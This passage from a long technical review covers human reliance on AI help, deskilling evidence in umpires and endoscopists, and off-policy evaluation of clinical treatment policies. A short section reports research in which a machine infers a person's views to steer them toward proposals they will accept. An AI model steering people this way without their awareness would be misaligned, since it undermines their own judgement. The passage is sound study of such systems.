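The same thing can happen in the braking example if automatic braking gradually turns the attentive driver into the distracted one. At the short gap, the gain from a forced stop then rises from 1.9 to 11.4. A machine that updates its model from recent records will find more states that seem to need an intervention, and the extra interventions may increase the driver's reliance further. If it forces a stop half the time, the expected outcome is −6.7, which is worse than the −2.9 the driver once managed alone. The guarantee that help is never worse than silence still holds in the updated model, but only because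 the baseline is now the distracted driver.

### Advice, silence and skill

Automation bias can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation that they would have rejected on their own judgement. A model with a fixed human policy can account for this if the person's response to advice is stable. Suppose a person working alone makes mistakes in 10% of critical states, and the machine fails to catch the mistake in 2% of critical states. The machine also recommends a mistake in one in ten of the critical states that the person would have handled correctly, or 9% of all critical states. If the person accepts half of these wrong recommendations, they add 4.5 points, for a total error rate of 6.5%. If the person accepts them all, the total is 11%, which is higher than the person's error rate alone.

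A machine can also affect people while it is silent. Someone who knows it is running may take silence as a sign that all is well and look less carefully. The person then doesn't act as they would have without the machine, although the models in earlier sections assume that they do whenever the machine defers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) cites two experiments that fit this pattern. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during bowel examinations when a detection program was running. In the other, doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

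*Deskilling* is a loss of unaided ability, for instance through lack of practice. Unlike a lapse of attention, it should persist when the machine is off. Testing people without the machine can reveal a decline, but it is hard to distinguish lost skill from lower motivation this way.

### Tennis umpires and electronic review

Tennis lets researchers measure how people change when they know a machine may correct them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system would confirm or overturn it. Hawk-Eye gives umpires no advice before their first call. At some tournaments, it had recorded where balls landed before players could challenge calls, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses Hawk-Eye's records to compare umpires' first calls in 109 matches without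 review and 589 with it.

There was no sign that the umpires became less accurate overall. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, the rate of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be due to chance. But the kind of mistake changed. When a ball landed up to 20 mm out, the rate at which umpires wrongly called it in rose by 8.6 points, from about 25%. When a ball landed up to 20 mm in, the rate at which they wrongly called it out fell by 4.1 points.

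This may be because a mistaken "out" call is more awkward to reverse. Reversing a mistaken "in" call usually settles the point, but a mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision. Within matches, umpires tended to avoid the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had already exposed, and they adjusted more after a mistaken "out" call.

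Almog and colleagues calculated what a designer would have predicted by assuming that the umpires' first calls would stay the same. The table gives the number of errors left per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line:

| | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, if umpires had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| With review, using the umpires' actual first calls | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

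The fixed-policy prediction underestimates how many errors review removes, and it also mispredicts the mix of mistaken "in" and "out" calls. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, review is worth less than the prediction implies.

The average also doesn't show that some difficult decisions got worse. For serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the rate of wrong first calls rose by 7.3 percentage points.

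The tournaments did not adopt review at random, and nearly all the matches without it came earlier. Almog and colleagues measured the shift in errors as the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line, which was 14.5 points. Among only the events that had matches both with and without review, the difference fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The data also can't show whether umpires were responding to an algorithm in particular or would have responded to any public review.

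Almog and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that found related changes in umpires after Major League Baseball let players challenge ball and strike calls. Michopoulos and colleagues found that pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within a game. Lee and colleagues found that umpires briefly adjust their close calls after a decision is overturned.

### Endoscopists working without AI

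The umpires changed which mistakes they made, but they may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked for a decline in unaided performance among doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors in the study had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

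| Period | Program | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before introduction | Not yet available | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

After the program was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas in 6 fewer patients per 100 than before, a statistically significant fall. Using the program seems to raise detection by about 3 points, but doctors using it still did no better than they had before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of such programs, because exposure to AI may have made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

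Other changes could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result. But the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it can't rule out that busier doctors hurried.

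The two centres with the highest initial rates had the biggest falls, which may partly reflect a return to more typical results after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

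The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
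|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial one. But the experienced doctors had not benefited from the program while using it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

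The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time Pedersen and colleagues tested them, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears once people stop using AI.

In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence for deskilling in this field is therefore still weak, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as a source of hypotheses.

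A decline in one skill may come with a gain elsewhere. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who leave detection to a program may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the program is off or wrong.

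### Choosing a short tip

Some designers try to improve the person's policy. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) describes a program that finds one short tip for people to learn, in the form "if this condition holds, take action a".

Ideally, the program would choose the tip that most increases J, the expected total reward, when people follow it. However, the existing records show only the states that people reach without the tip. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), gives a way around this. It starts from an exact formula for how far any policy π falls short of the optimal policy, π\*:

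J(π\*) − J(π) = E_π[Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))]

V\* and Q\* are optimal-play values, and the average is over the states and actions that occur under π. Each term is the reward that one action gives up. Applying the formula to the person with and without the tip, and subtracting, gives the benefit of the tip. If the tip hardly changes which states occur, this benefit is roughly

E_{π_H}[Σ (Q\*(s, a_tip) − Q\*(s, a_H))]

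where a_H is the person's recorded action and a_tip is the action they would have taken with the tip. The program can calculate this from the records for every candidate tip and pick the best one.

Suppose one tip would change 10 recorded actions and gain 3 points each time, while another would change 50 and gain 0.2 points each time. The program picks the first because it gains 30 points in total, compared with 10 for the second. If the program only counted how often people depart from optimal play, it would pick the second.

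The approximation can fail badly when a tip leads people into unfamiliar situations. In the decision tree from the section on what to recommend, it values "go right" at 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, but the true effect is −0.5 for the person who then chooses at random. The records contain no visits to the second choice, so the program never counts the mistakes the person would make there. According to the 2021 version, states did not shift much in practice, but according to the 2025 version, people who follow a tip reach unfamiliar situations and have to learn what to do there. Whether a tip helps can therefore depend on whether people learn the rest of the plan.

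### The kitchen experiments

Bastani and colleagues tested the tips in a game where players manage a chef, a sous-chef and a server to complete four burgers in as few steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, and the three workers do these jobs at different speeds.

In the harder version, 1,011 people played two rounds with all three workers and then four without the chef. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned them to receive one of three tips, or none, in the rounds without the chef:

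| Tip | How Bastani and colleagues chose it | Players with a perfect final round |
|---|---|---|
| "Server should cook twice" | The program's estimate of the benefit | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Most popular among earlier players | Less than 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Frequent differences from optimal play | Less than 1% |
| None | | Less than 1% |

Players given the program's tip took an average of 37.1 steps in the final round, where the minimum is 34. Following the tip about plating is also part of optimal play, but players who saw that tip did worse than those who saw no tip. In an easier version with all three workers and 1,317 players, 35% of those given the program's tip played the final round perfectly, compared with 24–29% in the other groups.

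The program's tip seemed wrong at first because the server cooks slowly, and players were less likely to follow it than the popular tip. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. These players also discovered other parts of the best strategy, including having the server chop once, which none of the tips mentioned.

Simply getting people to follow the tip did much less. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, some were paid to follow it in the first two rounds without the chef. They were 18% more likely to follow it in the last round, after the payments had stopped, but saved only 0.4 steps. Adding a message that high-performing players followed the tip made players 13% more likely to follow it but saved almost no steps.

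The experiments show that people can learn more from a tip than its literal content. They don't show whether players would keep their new skill without the tip, because it stayed on the screen until the end. Each player also faced the same puzzle in every round without the chef, so it is unclear how much the lesson would help in a different kitchen.

### Help that leaves room for learning

A machine that helps less now may do as well in the long run. In the example at the start of this section, full assistance caught 80% of errors, but the person's own error rate rose to 30%, so 6% of decisions were still wrong. A machine that catches only 40% of errors, but leaves the person's own error rate at 10%, also leaves 6% of decisions wrong. If both machines stop working, the person who had full assistance makes three times as many errors as the person who had less.

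Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without the machine to preserve skill, and suggest that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. But the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the program after it arrived. If the decline was real, routine work without AI was not enough to prevent it, although deliberate training might be.

Teachers often give a learner temporary support and withdraw it as the learner improves, a practice called scaffolding. Bragg and Brunskill (2020) use the term "learning-compatible performance support" for help that also lets the person learn. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) write in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* that earlier work of this kind did not consider complex tasks in which one skill builds on another, as when a driver has to learn to steer before practising sharp turns.

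Srivastava and colleagues developed a coaching method for such tasks and tested it on a simulated racetrack. The car first blends the learner's commands with those of an automatic driver, which has 80% of the control. The program compares these laps with the learner's unaided ones and picks the skill that improves most with help. If help improves a learner's steering score by 5 points and their braking score by 1, the program picks steering. This follows the educational idea of a *zone of proximal development*, which is what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

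The learner then practises with full control of the chosen skill, while the automatic driver keeps 80% of the control over the others. Someone practising steering, for example, gets help with the accelerator and brakes but none with the wheel.

Of the 50 people in the study, 30 took part in the main test. All 30 drove two laps with strong assistance, and then practised for five minutes, either alone or with the coaching method. They finished with three unaided laps:

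| Average change from the first unaided laps | Practised alone | Coached |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |

Both differences between the groups were statistically significant. The final laps were unaided, so they measure what people had learned, but the study didn't retest them days later. It also had no group that practised a randomly chosen skill with the same kind of help, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right skill.

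Participants did not always notice that they were learning. One found the steering practice difficult and didn't feel any better at it while practicing, but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. A machine trained on people's reports of how helpful it is might therefore learn to avoid the kind of practice that teaches them most.

### Planning for a person who changes

A machine can plan for reliance if the designer includes the person's current skill in the state, as with changing adherence. Suppose there are two periods and the person's error rate starts at 10%. If the machine helps in the first period, the rate rises to 30% in the second; otherwise it stays at 10%. The machine will be available in the second period with probability q, and it catches 80% of errors whenever it helps.

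Adding the expected error rates for the two periods gives 32 − 24q points if the machine helps at first, and 20 − 8q if it doesn't. Helping is better only when q is above 0.75. A planner that treats the human policy as fixed would help at any q, because its model leaves out the rise in the person's error rate.

This approach lets the machine accept worse results now to preserve people's skill for later, but the designer has to know how quickly people lose and regain that skill. The studies of endoscopists don't yet provide reliable estimates of these rates, even for that one profession.

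A person can also respond strategically to the machine. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model a team in which the machine proposes an action and the person either allows it or overrides it at some cost to themselves. The person has their own view of the task, which may be mistaken or short-sighted. They override the proposed action, a_m, if

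V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a_m) > c_h

where V_h and Q_h are the values as the person sees them and c_h is the cost of overriding. The machine starts with a set of possible views that the person might hold, and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each response. It can then choose proposals that the person is likely to allow.

In one example, a person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant but can't resist a doughnut shop on the way. A self-driving car that takes the shortest route will pass the shop, and the person will take control and stop there. A detour that avoids the shop is two steps longer. If the person incurs a penalty of 1 for each step and 3 for an override, they will allow the detour, because the shop doesn't yet tempt them from far away.

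The designer can also set the machine's penalty or reward for an override. An automated car might be penalized for making its driver take over, while an autopilot might be rewarded for safely prompting a pilot whose attention is fading to take over. A good proposal may look wrong to a person who can't see everything the machine sees, and the machine may need time to bring their beliefs closer to its own before they will allow the proposal.

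Çelikok and colleagues found in simulations that the machine could infer people's limitations and steer them towards better decisions if the penalty for overriding it was high enough. In their model, people's actions can depend on what the machine proposes, which a fixed policy for each state can't capture. But the designer needs a set of possible views of the task that includes one close to the person's real view. The version in the simulations also assumes that people expect the machine to agree with them from the next step onwards. It keeps the person's view of the task fixed, so it represents strategic responses but not deskilling.

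Nofshin and colleagues (2024) instead let the machine act on the causes of a person's decisions, such as how heavily they discount the future. Suppose a patient rates the effort of an exercise session at 1 and its later benefit at 5. If they give later benefits a weight of 0.1, the benefit is worth 0.5 to them today and they skip the session. If the machine can raise that weight to 0.3, perhaps by showing the patient their progress, the benefit is worth 1.5 and they exercise. Unlike a bonus for one session, the higher weight would also affect later decisions for as long as it lasts. The designer has to assume that the patient weighs effort against later benefits in roughly this way, and needs to know how much each message changes the weight. If the patient skips sessions because of pain, the machine will be targeting the wrong cause.

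## Measuring reward with simulated people, experiments and past records

To find out whether a machine helps, a researcher needs at least three results: how the person does alone, how the machine does alone, and how the two do together. Subtracting the person's result from the pair's gives the benefit of adding the machine, and subtracting the machine's result from the pair's gives the benefit, in reward, of keeping the person.

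Different systems also have to intervene equally often before their results are comparable. Suppose the same driving program can override a driver, and two gates, A and B, choose the moments:

| Who drives | Steps with an override | Trips without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 0% | 50% |
| Program alone | 100% | 80% |
| Driver with gate A | 40% | 72% |
| Driver with gate A at a stricter threshold | 10% | 60% |
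| Driver with gate B | 10% | 66% |
| Driver with overrides at random moments | 10% | 54% |

Gate A looks better than gate B until a stricter threshold lowers its rate to gate B's. The last row splits gate B's 16-point gain into four points from letting the program drive a tenth of the time and 12 from choosing good moments. A researcher comparing two ways of choosing the action would keep the moments the same and change only the action.

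The override rate to match is the one that occurs during the test. Drivers who make different mistakes reach different situations, so the same threshold can produce many more overrides for one driver than for another.

### Whether pairs beat their better member

No pair in the table does as well as the program alone, and this is a common result in real experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To combine results from different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g:

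| The pair compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The machines usually helped people, but on average a person and a machine together did worse than the better of the two alone. The average difference was −0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options. It was +0.19 when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but that gain could have been due to chance.

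Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People alone classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI again with 73% and the two together with 90%.

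Using the higher-scoring party as the baseline makes the test slightly too hard for the pair, because the higher of two measured averages is partly luck. If the two are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, the higher one will be about 0.06 too high on average. That error would explain only a small part of the −0.23.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the AI and the person. Their average effect was positive (+0.22) but far from significant. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about machines that override people, or that stay silent most of the time. It doesn't rule out results like the one in the wildfire game, where people choosing from a narrowed set of options did slightly better than the program.

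Later evidence suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and were not told the right answer after each case. Ten of the papers included such feedback in some conditions.

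With feedback, human-AI pairs scored 0.12 above their better member, and without it they scored 0.17 below, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, pairs scored 0.3 above their better member with feedback, again not clearly different from zero, and 0.31 below without it. An explanation may help mainly when people can check whether answers with that kind of explanation turn out to be right.

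None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational. Most of the studies also reported only an average over all cases, which hides any improvement from first to last. When a machine advises on a long sequence of decisions, the later cases matter more, and feedback may come too late or be too noisy to learn from. A doctor who changes a dose on Monday may not know until Friday whether it helped, and by then has changed several other things.

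### Simulated people and live participants

Earlier sections described tests with simulated people as well as real ones. The simulated people were mostly of three kinds:

| Simulated person | How it decides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Sometimes takes a random action | Mistakes that share a cause and come in runs |
| Delayed | Acts late or repeats its last action | Misunderstandings of the task |
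| Cloned from data | Copies the choices in past records | Reactions to a machine that those records did not include |

These omissions affect the results. If a noisy driver makes mistakes independently in 10% of steps, the chance that any three consecutive steps are all mistakes is one in a thousand. A driver who looks at a phone for three seconds at a time will make three mistakes in a row far more often, even if both drivers make the same number of mistakes overall. A machine that copes well with single mistakes could therefore do well in the simulation and badly on the road.

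A simulation can show what a method would achieve if people behaved like the model. It is also good at finding failures, because one kind of simulated pilot that does worse with help is enough to show that the method isn't safe for everyone. And it can run the many episodes needed to detect small effects. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 52%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 9,800 episodes in each condition. A study with 20 participants would need 490 episodes per person per condition, and more in practice, because episodes by the same person resemble each other. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% requires only about 90 episodes per condition.

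Only tests with live participants can show whether people accept the advice, how much effort it takes to use, and whether they start to behave differently. But these tests are small, so researchers often choose cases where they expect a large effect. The chess study, for example, used only positions with a predicted gap of at least 20 percentage points. Suppose a machine's move improves the chance of winning by 20 points in 2% of positions and makes no difference in the rest. A test on the selected positions will show a gain of 20 points, while the average gain over all positions is 0.4 points.

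The choice of cases can also affect how often people seem to agree with a machine. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on doctors that used 24 patient scenarios. Experts picked 12 of them to cover several situations, including three patients for whom both of the program's suggested doses were similar to earlier clinicians' doses, and six for whom only one was. This mixture helps show how doctors respond to different kinds of disagreement, but not how often they would disagree with the program on a normal day.

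When people must follow the machine's advice, as in the chess study, the experiment measures only how good the machine's actions are. If people were free to refuse, the advice could help less, because they may refuse good advice, or more, because they may refuse bad advice or improve on it.

In medicine, researchers often test live clinicians on the records of past patients. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians decide on real cases with help from an AI that recommended treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such a study shows what clinicians would choose without putting patients at risk, but it can't show how a patient would have fared under those choices, because the patient has already received some other treatment.

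### Estimating a policy from old records

Researchers can sometimes estimate that missing outcome statistically. Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy to estimate the value of another. Here, the records come from the human policy π_H, and the policy being evaluated is the effective policy of person and machine together. The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the effective policy would have been more likely than π_H to produce.

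Suppose clinicians made a single decision for each of 100 patients, giving a drug to 20 of them, and 15 of those 20 survived. To estimate survival if everyone received the drug, the method gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimate is 5 × 15/100, or 75%, the survival rate among the treated.

With several decisions, the weights multiply. For a record with states s_t and actions a_t, the weight is

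w = Π_t π_eff(a_t|s_t) / π_H(a_t|s_t)

and the estimated value of the new policy is

(1/n) Σ_i w_i G_i

where n is the number of records and G_i is the total reward in record i.

When the machine defers in a state, the effective policy is the same as the human policy, so the factor for that step is 1. When the machine overrides, the factor is 1/π_H(a|s) if the person took the machine's action and 0 otherwise. Every override therefore removes some records and increases the weight of the others.

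Suppose each record has 20 decisions, and at each one the person has a 20% chance of taking the action the machine would choose. If the machine overrides three decisions, its choices match the person's in 0.2³ of the records, or 8 in 1,000, and each matching record has a weight of 5³ = 125. About 80 of 10,000 records are useful. If the machine replaces all 20 decisions, only one record in 5²⁰ matches, and its weight is about 10¹⁴. A researcher would need more than seven quadrillion records to find 80 that match.

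Advice that people can refuse is easier to evaluate than an override. Suppose a person follows advice with probability 0.5 and otherwise acts according to π_H, which chooses the recommended action with probability 0.2. Advice then raises the probability of that action to 0.6, so a record's weight is multiplied by 3 if it contains the recommended action and by 0.5 if it contains another. No record gets a weight of zero, and the largest possible weight after three pieces of advice is 27.

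The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each record's weight, is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. With 10,000 records, it is about 1,250 for three pieces of advice and 80 for three overrides. But the calculation uses the adherence level, which can't be estimated from records of people who never received advice.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that importance sampling is correct on average, but its estimates can vary greatly between samples when the two policies rarely choose the same actions. In 1,000 records with three overrides each, the expected number of matches is eight, and each match has a weight of 125. If ten records match and all ten patients survived, the estimated survival rate is 125 × 10/1,000, or 125%.

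*Weighted* importance sampling avoids such impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. In this example it gives 100%, which is possible but still depends on only ten patients. According to *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021), the weighted version introduces some bias but often varies less. If no record matches, it gives no estimate, because the weights add up to zero.

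### What the estimate assumes

Importance sampling works only if the person sometimes takes the actions the machine would choose. If clinicians never give a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, their records can't show what that dose would do.

Computing the weights also requires the probabilities in π_H, which researchers usually have to estimate from the same records. If the true probability of each of the machine's three actions is 0.2 but the model estimates 0.1, the weight becomes 1,000 instead of 125, and the plain estimate is eight times too high. The weighted version cancels an error that is the same for every matching record, but not one that is larger for some patients than for others.

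A further assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding of the kind that made both treatments look useless in the earlier coin example.

Finally, using a factor of 1 for a silent step assumes that people decide as they did before they had the machine. If they have come to rely on it, the estimate will be wrong even for those steps.

A researcher can reduce the problem of extreme weights with *fitted Q-evaluation*. This method starts from the last decision and works backwards, fitting a function that predicts the total reward if the new policy makes all the remaining decisions. It can learn from records that only partly match the policy, but the function must fit the data well, and the method still assumes no unmeasured confounding.

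### The AI Clinician

Work on sepsis made this approach well known in medicine. Patients with sepsis may need intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors adjust both repeatedly without firm rules for the best doses. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston to recommend these doses. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested a dose of each treatment.

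The program recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians had given. The main finding, as summarised in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, was that patients whose actual doses were closest to the suggested ones had the best survival rates, and outcomes got worse as the difference grew. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that death rates in the validation data were significantly lower when prescribers' doses agreed with the program's. It concludes that such systems exceed "by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians" in improving outcomes.

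That conclusion is much too strong, because the same pattern can appear when the dose makes no difference. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, and that 10% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones die whatever dose they receive. If clinicians give the suggested dose to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, 18% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 42% of the others. Adjusting for severity would remove this difference, but only if the records measure severity well.

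Komorowski and colleagues also used weighted importance sampling and estimated that the program's policy would improve survival. The 20-decision example above is about the right scale for an intensive care stay, since 20 blocks of four hours cover just over three days. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that, when a policy recommends a single treatment at each decision, importance sampling in effect selects the patients who received every treatment it recommends. Over a long stay there may be very few such patients, and the estimate then depends on their outcomes.

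How researchers choose a policy can add to the error. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* that earlier work, lacking a standard procedure, often used strategies that may lead to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. If a researcher trains 50 policies and reports the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is likely too high. Testing the chosen policy on a separate set of records, used only once at the end, avoids this error but leaves fewer records for training.

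### When to start vasopressin

More recently, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal JAMA. Doctors usually treat septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and the dose of norepinephrine.

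They trained it on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on others, including 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In those external records, the learned rule differed from what clinicians had done in several ways:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time of starting, after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
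| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule's expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher on the study's own scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for the patient's recorded condition, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when clinicians' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

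The rule and the clinicians agreed less often than these results might suggest. At least 5,698 of the 8,884 patients whom the rule would have treated never received vasopressin. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it, only 338 (14%) received it in the hour the rule chose.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unmeasured confounder could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of agreeing with the rule and the risk of death by about that factor. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Attentive care could be such a confounder, since a team that watches a patient closely may start vasopressin sooner and also notice other problems in time.

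In one of the checks that supported the finding, agreement with the rule had no significant association with whether patients died in odd or even time blocks, an outcome it shouldn't affect. But the association with mortality was no longer significant when the researchers gave later rewards slightly less weight, used two-hour instead of one-hour blocks, or weighted all parts of the reward equally. A real benefit might shrink under these changes, but a result that depends on such choices is a weak reason to treat nearly three times as many patients.

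Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs also suggest a smaller effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to judging such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04, and advises caution because the study reported a larger benefit than expected. The trials don't directly contradict the study, because a drug that does little on average could still help if doctors gave it to the right patients at the right time.

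A trial can test part of that idea. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to periods in which doctors add vasopressin either early, when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or late, when it reaches 0.4. Care teams may depart from the assigned strategy if they think a patient needs something else. The trial compares early with late treatment under ordinary conditions, but it doesn't test the learned rule, which also considers the time since shock began, organ function and lactate.

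### A gain that disappeared

A large E-value would not have been conclusive either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained programs to choose drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using the records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. Each patient had only two decision points, on admission and at discharge, with six possible treatments. Even so, importance sampling had an effective sample size of about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. One treatment accounted for only 1.7% of prescriptions, so evaluating a policy that chose it twice for a typical patient would mean giving a matching patient's record a weight of about 3,500.

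Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. When the reward was mostly the patient's level of disability after three months, the learned policy seemed to beat the physicians by 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the gain to 0.0101 and gave an E-value of 18.37. This E-value isn't comparable with the vasopressin study's 1.46, because Rhee calculated it from the ratio of the gain to its standard error, which can be large even when the gain is tiny.

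Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and subtracted this prediction from the reward, so that the reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than expected. The gain fell to 0.0033, and to 0.0025 when Rhee adjusted the penalty for deterioration in the same way. Neither figure was statistically significant. For the 35,744 patients with a disability score after one year, the same adjustment changed a gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

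Rhee attributes the original gain to confounding within the reward: the disability score mostly reflects how ill patients were at the start, and sicker patients receive more intensive treatment. A prediction based only on a patient's condition before treatment is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so subtracting it from the reward lowers the value of both policies equally and shouldn't change the true difference between them. The estimated difference changed anyway, which suggests that the fitted function had not separated the effect of treatment from that of initial illness. Researchers can use the same subtraction to check other estimates. If the estimated difference between policies changes a lot, it is unreliable.

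The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, but Rhee's tests suggest that it removes only about a quarter of a true treatment effect, too little to explain the fall from 0.0101 to 0.0025. The remaining gain could be real, but it would be very small.

Rhee also compared the gains estimated by fitted Q-evaluation with the gains the learning programs predicted for themselves. Over about 450 training runs, the programs' predictions were 5 to 131 times larger. A program that chooses the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, so its own predictions are a poor test of its policy.

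### Physicians with imperfect sepsis advice

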